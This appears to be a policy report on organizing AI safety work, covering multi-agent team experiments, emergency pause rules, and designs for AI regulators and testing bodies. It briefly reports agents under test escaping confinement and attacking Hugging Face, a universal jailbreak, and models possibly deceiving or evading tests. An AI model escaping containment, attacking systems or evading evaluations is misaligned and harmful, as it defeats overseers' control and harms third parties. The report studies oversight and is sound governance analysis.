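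One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal if missed. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% at $4,000 each comes to $1,080 per patient across the whole group. The other job was to recommend 50 news articles from a set in which half were misinformation and the most popular articles were mostly false.

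Ordinary teams scored worse on safety than a single agent doing the whole job. In the sepsis task, they scored 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, but about one point lower with Sonnet 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues then changed the team's structure. The table gives the gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
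|---|---|---|
| One agent doing the whole job | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| A designated safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| A written safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents, responsible for the safety of the finished system and able to change any file, including other agents' work. Before dividing up the job, the manager wrote a safety document that set out what the whole system had to achieve. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement. The lead alone had no measurable effect in the news task, so the case for appointing a lead without a safety document is weaker than it appears from the sepsis figure.

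Two better-known arrangements did badly. Safety review, in which a reviewer considered the whole system before approving each piece of work, did not reliably close the gap in either task. It made no consistent difference whether the reviewers were dedicated agents, fellow coders or the manager. Shared responsibility, in which every coder was personally responsible for the whole system's safety, did not close the gap in the sepsis task.

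The transcripts suggest this happened because agents in teams kept to their own parts, so they were less likely to run the finished program on real data or fix the harm they found. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 76% of the gain from the lead but only 6% of the gain from the document. The document seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious. These percentages are less certain than the gains, because the experiments randomly assigned the team structures but only observed the agents' behaviour.

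Psychologists have found similar diffusion of responsibility among human bystanders, so the result probably has some bearing on people. Several things may not carry over:

- The agents had no careers, friendships or bonuses, and a human safety lead who rewrites a colleague's work the day before a launch has all three to think about.
- The lead needed nobody's permission to make a change, whereas OpenAI's advisory group can only recommend.
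- The agents shared one model, so the lead's influence couldn't come from knowing more than the others. The experiments therefore don't test what Lawrence and Lorsch found about competence.
- Each safety goal was a number that an agent could check within the run. A company deciding whether a model is deceptive has no such number.

### Local discretion and central control

Letting a safety lead step in anywhere does not settle who should decide when there is no time to consult. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that this question has no good answer for some technologies. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, so the people on the spot need discretion to investigate and improvise. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly forces the next, leaving little time to intervene. Such a system needs central control, with responses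 fixed in advance and followed without argument. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought no organization could be centralized and decentralized at once. He concluded that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable.

A release decision is not tightly coupled in this sense. OpenAI could delay GPT-6.1 Astra for weeks at a commercial cost, and the delay put nobody in danger. A model that is already acting can require a much faster response. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had escaped confinement and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain puts the attack at over 17,000 separate actions in a weekend, or roughly 350 an hour if spread evenly over 48 hours. A committee that meets to read reports can reasonably decide on a release, but it can't respond to an attack at that speed.

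In 1991, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini replied to Perrow's argument with evidence from studies of air traffic control, an electricity grid and US Navy aircraft carriers. These are high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. They followed rank and written procedures in routine conditions. When the pace rose, authority moved to whoever had the relevant skill, regardless of rank, and in emergencies people took up roles they had rehearsed. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck could suspend flight operations without asking a superior. Central control came beforehand, through training and agreed limits, which made local discretion safer.

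OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Leaders have decided in advance that uncertainty means stopping, so the people on duty only have to judge the alarm. The rule would be firmer if it named one person who must order the pause, since three teams that share a duty may each wait for the others.

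Half an hour is also enough time for about 175 actions at the average rate of the Hugging Face attack. Some responses would therefore have to be automatic, which is closer to Perrow's central control than to a sailor's judgment. The carrier comparison is also limited because crews launch and land aircraft thousands of times with equipment they know well. An AI developer can rehearse how to pause a training run, but its staff will have had much less practice with the newest model. Even organizations with good records may owe something to luck. In 1993, the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the history of the American nuclear weapons command and found a series of near-accidents.

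## How AI regulators can combine flexible testing with predictable enforcement

An AI regulator may have to test models with methods that change every few months and fine companies under rules that stay the same for everyone. Testing calls for something like Burns and Stalker's organic system, and fining for something closer to their mechanistic one, so an agency that does both needs more than one way of managing its staff.

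### Work and results that managers cannot see

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted public agencies by whether their managers can observe the daily work of staff and whether they can observe its results.

| Type of agency | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the results? | Example | Usual way of managing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | A tax office, which can count both returns and revenue | Targets |
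| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime, whose drills may or may not win a war | Standard procedures |
| Craft | No | Yes | The same army in battle | Discretion, judged by results |
| Coping | No | No | A school | Hiring good people and reacting to complaints |

Wilson didn't write about AI, so applying his scheme to AI regulators is an inference. Imposing penalties looks procedural, because managers can read every step of the reasoning behind a fine but can hardly tell whether it deters other companies. Investigation is closer to craft, because managers can't follow months of interviews and document review in detail but can see whether the resulting case holds up.

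Testing is the hardest task to manage. Suppose an expert spends two weeks trying to make a model help with a cyberattack and reports failure. The model may be safe, or the expert may have missed a method that works, and a manager can't tell which. Counting completed tests would reward staff for running easy ones. Managers can instead make the results visible by giving testers a model with a known hidden fault and seeing whether they find it, or by comparing old test reports with the faults that outsiders discover after release. Testing then becomes more like a craft, and managers have better grounds for trusting testers with discretion.

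Wilson's scheme favours set procedures for writing standards, because managers can see the drafts but not their effect on safety. But the science behind the drafts is changing quickly, so Burns and Stalker's scheme favours a looser system. A regulator can probably satisfy both by fixing whom the drafters must consult and how often they revise, and leaving the technical content to specialists.

### Fixed rules for penalties

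Unlike a company, which can drop a supplier on a hunch, a public agency that fines a company has to show that it applied a known rule, treated rivals alike and kept a record that a court can review. Wilson emphasized that such constraints shape public agencies as much as their tasks do. In the fit formula from the start of this report, they would keep the suited level of formalization for penalties above zero, however fast the technology changes.

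Predictable enforcement conflicts with flexible testing. If a regulator updates its tests every quarter, a model that passed in March can fail in April even though nobody has changed it. A fine would then punish the developer for failing a test that didn't exist when it released the model. If the regulator freezes its tests to avoid this, it can fine developers fairly, but only for failing tests that no longer measure the danger.

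Regulators can attach fines to duties that don't depend on the latest test, such as submitting a model, giving truthful information and carrying out an ordered fix. California already has a duty of this kind. According to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the state has required the largest developers since January to report serious incidents within 15 days. A court can easily check whether a company met the deadline, although people can argue about what counts as serious. Under this approach, a bad result on a new test would lead to an investigation or an order, and the company would face a fine only if it ignored the order.

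### Three public bodies compared

The European Union's AI Act partly follows this pattern. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers. It can fine them for breaking the Act's substantive duties, and also for withholding information, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a measure it has requested. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

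Below that ceiling, the Commission sets the fine by considering how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Act gives the Commission more freedom in testing. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and a scientific panel can alert it to new risks.

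The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, says it is designed "like a startup in the government". It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and early access to leading models. Gadinis reports that the Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a method that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request) and published the result. But the Institute is not a regulator and cannot fine anyone.

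The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the U.S. Commerce Department, describes the role of its AI center in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISSI, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

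The center's organization has been unstable. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, found that the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned within months, and the head of NIST now fills in. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. The center still publishes guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out particular tasks.

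| Body | People and money | Legal powers | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | Tests by agreement; no fines | Low by design |
| EU AI Office | About 140 staff planned in 2024 | The Commission can demand access, request changes and impose fines | High for penalties, lower for testing |
| US CAISSI | $10 million a year; no permanent head | Tests by agreement; no fines | A written remit, but unsettled reporting lines |

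Only one body on this list can punish, and it gained that power very recently. A different body has the strongest testing resources. At CAISSI, authority has been moving towards the White House rather than towards its experts, so its loose reporting lines don't make it organic in Burns and Stalker's sense.

### A review of up to thirty days

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American testing body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices US brokers under government supervision. Developers would voluntarily submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the United States.

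The steps come from Hassabis's outline, but the split between rules and judgement is an inference.

| Step | What a written rule can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models qualify | Whether benchmark scores pass the thresholds | Which benchmarks still track dangerous abilities |
| Receiving the model | The deadline, the form of access and the security measures | Whether the version submitted is close enough to the one users will get |
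| Testing | How to run the known cyber and biology tests | Where to look for new faults, and whether odd behaviour is deception |
| Deciding the result | The pass mark, written reasons and a right of reply | How much weight to give an ambiguous finding |
| Updating the tests | A quarterly date | Which tests to retire and what should replace them |
| Following up after release | The deadline for fixing a fault | How serious the fault is |

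The work in the judgement column will probably take most of the 30 days. Suppose, with invented figures, that the standard tests take five days and produce six odd results, each of which takes a pair of experts four days to investigate. One pair would finish on day 29, leaving one day for the decision and the developer's reply. If a second developer submits a similar model in the same week, the investigations would take one pair 48 days, so the body would need two pairs to finish on time. The odd results correspond to the exceptions that overload managers in Galbraith's account. A standards body that hires only enough experts for an average month will have to rush its reviews or miss its deadline in a busy month.

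Hassabis also wants the body to develop held-out tests, which developers can't see in advance and so can't train a model to pass. That makes the tests more reliable but the law less predictable. Examination boards handle this problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the questions secret. A standards body could publish the abilities it tests and the pass marks, and let an independent appeal panel see the questions.

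It is harder to decide when to make the review compulsory. Hassabis would do so once the protocol is "shown to be effective and robust", but leaves open who would judge that and on what evidence. Making the review compulsory too early fixes poor tests in law, but until it is compulsory, a developer with a dangerous model can decline to submit it.

### Separate funders, and certificates for processes

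Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, accept the FINRA model as a reasonable start. They would split the work into three functions from the outset, with separate structures and separate money:

- **Specifications** define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only money from outside the industry should pay for them.
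- **Infrastructure** is the shared testing equipment. AI companies should pay for this, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, so that different evaluators' results are comparable.
- **Evaluation** is the testing itself. Institutions with a record of public-interest work should do it, for example RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights.

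Their main reason is that credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. To limit this kind of conflict, FINRA gives public members a majority on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues note that those members' own interests can shift over time. The split lets a company pay for a test without deciding what result counts as a pass. They would also put funding and access in the same multiyear agreement, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Access would include models that the company uses only internally.

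They would also certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of issuing a certificate for one model on one date. Ball (2025) gives a reason to do so in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers were already making small updates to their models almost weekly. At that rate, a certificate would be about a dozen versions out of date after three months. Ball also concludes that the law should regulate the company as a whole, because "the model" may not stay a single, stable thing.

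In Wilson's terms, process certificates push the evaluator towards procedural work, where staff check whether a company followed its steps because they can't see whether the steps made anyone safer. A company could have an excellent process and still release a dangerous model. Evaluators should therefore keep testing individual models, partly to find out whether the processes they certify work.

### What has become of the proposal

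The proposal advanced quickly at first. Hassabis said the other major lab leaders broadly agreed, and he hoped to see the body working "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering such a regulator. By late July, a separate voluntary framework for federal review was close to final, but the review process and the definition of a frontier model were still unclear, according to Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026).

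In mid-September, the president said that all the country needed was a smart president (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Two weeks later, he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord allows for these steps to be made law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

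As of early December, the standards body does not appear to exist. The accord takes up the idea of checking processes, but auditors need a standard to check them against. Gadinis had argued shortly before the signing that a written standard was what was missing, and ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. A task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may reopen the question. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, wrote on October 5 that the task force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would make its report due in early February 2027.

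### Private regulators under government license

Ball proposes making regulation more flexible by having several regulators instead of one. The government would license private bodies, and a developer could choose to join one. The body would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care, and in return the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

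This division of labour is attractive under contingency theory. Nobody knows the best way to test a frontier model, so it makes sense for private bodies to try several methods while the government keeps the more stable job of granting and withdrawing licenses. A private body can also replace its methods without waiting for a legislature to act.

But competition rewards regulators for what their customers can see. A developer can easily compare two regulators' fees and delays, but the harms they are supposed to prevent are rare, so a lax regulator may look as good as a strict one for years. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. The government could also retest some models that private bodies have passed, but there are few frontier models to sample. Suppose a lax body wrongly passes one model in ten, and a retest always catches the error. Retesting five models would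 expose at least one mistake only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), and it would take about 20 retests to reach 88%. Competing licensed regulators therefore look better suited to developing test methods than to deciding alone whether the most dangerous models are safe.

### Capture, poor sharing and excess formality

A flexible testing body needs people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies that build those models. The AI Security Institute's vice-chair once led a team at OpenAI, and one of its research directors came from Google DeepMind. Such experience is valuable, but it also raises a reasonable worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Nguyen and colleagues suggest stable careers for evaluators and rules on conflicts of interest, so that a job in testing isn't just a step towards a job at a lab.

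Politicians can also reorganize a flexible body. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that the center's findings could be softened to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money and influence. Both could happen, because in Lawrence and Lorsch's terms the move would improve integration with decision-makers but reduce the differentiation that lets testers reach unwelcome results.

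A statute would protect a testing body better than an informal arrangement would, but perhaps not by much. Gadinis argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Gadinis instead proposes a private standard-setter like the one for international accounting. Its board members work full-time, have no ties to firms and draw salaries from a foundation they don't control, while public regulators can veto appointments but not standards. This is the most convincing reply to the political objection, but the accounting body took 28 years, from 1973 to 2001, to separate from the industry that funded it, and AI regulators are unlikely to have that long.

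Splitting a regulator into separate bodies also creates a risk that they won't share what they find. Wilson observed that agencies guard their autonomy and resist work that depends on others. The CFR design adds another barrier by dividing disclosure into three levels: public ratings, findings confidential to the lab, and classified details. Suppose a cleared evaluator learns that a model can evade a standard test. The people who write specifications may not have clearance, so they could keep requiring that test. A written duty to tell them the test is no longer reliable, without revealing the classified method, would solve much of this problem. Having a few cleared staff work with both groups would also help.

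Companies may also tell testers less if a finding can lead straight to a fine. American aviation has partly addressed a similar problem. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator has agreed not to use these reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. An AI regulator could protect voluntary reports in the same way while still punishing companies that conceal what the law requires them to disclose.

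A broader objection is that more oversight can leave an organization with less control. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that regulation encourages companies to add committees, policies and audits that spread authority so widely that nobody can act. In a bank that uses AI for lending, for example, technology, compliance, legal, data and operations staff may each hold part of the responsibility. Some new committees may be symbolic, such as an ethics committee that can't stop anything, and outside suppliers may control the AI system.

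Frimpong makes a conceptual argument without testing it, and does not claim that the inversion happens everywhere. The paper is about organizations that use AI, often from a supplier, so the point about lost control applies less to a developer that builds its own models. It may apply rather well to a regulator that depends on a developer for access and test results, since the regulator would be responsible for a judgement it couldn't check. The mechanism is still plausible, because Burns and Stalker saw mechanistic firms add posts and committees in much the same way and become slower.

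Regulators can check what a company can do as well as what it has written down. An inspector could ask who has the authority to shut off a model that night, then have the company run a shutdown drill and time it. If the decision has to wait for a committee that meets once a week, another policy document won't fix the delay.
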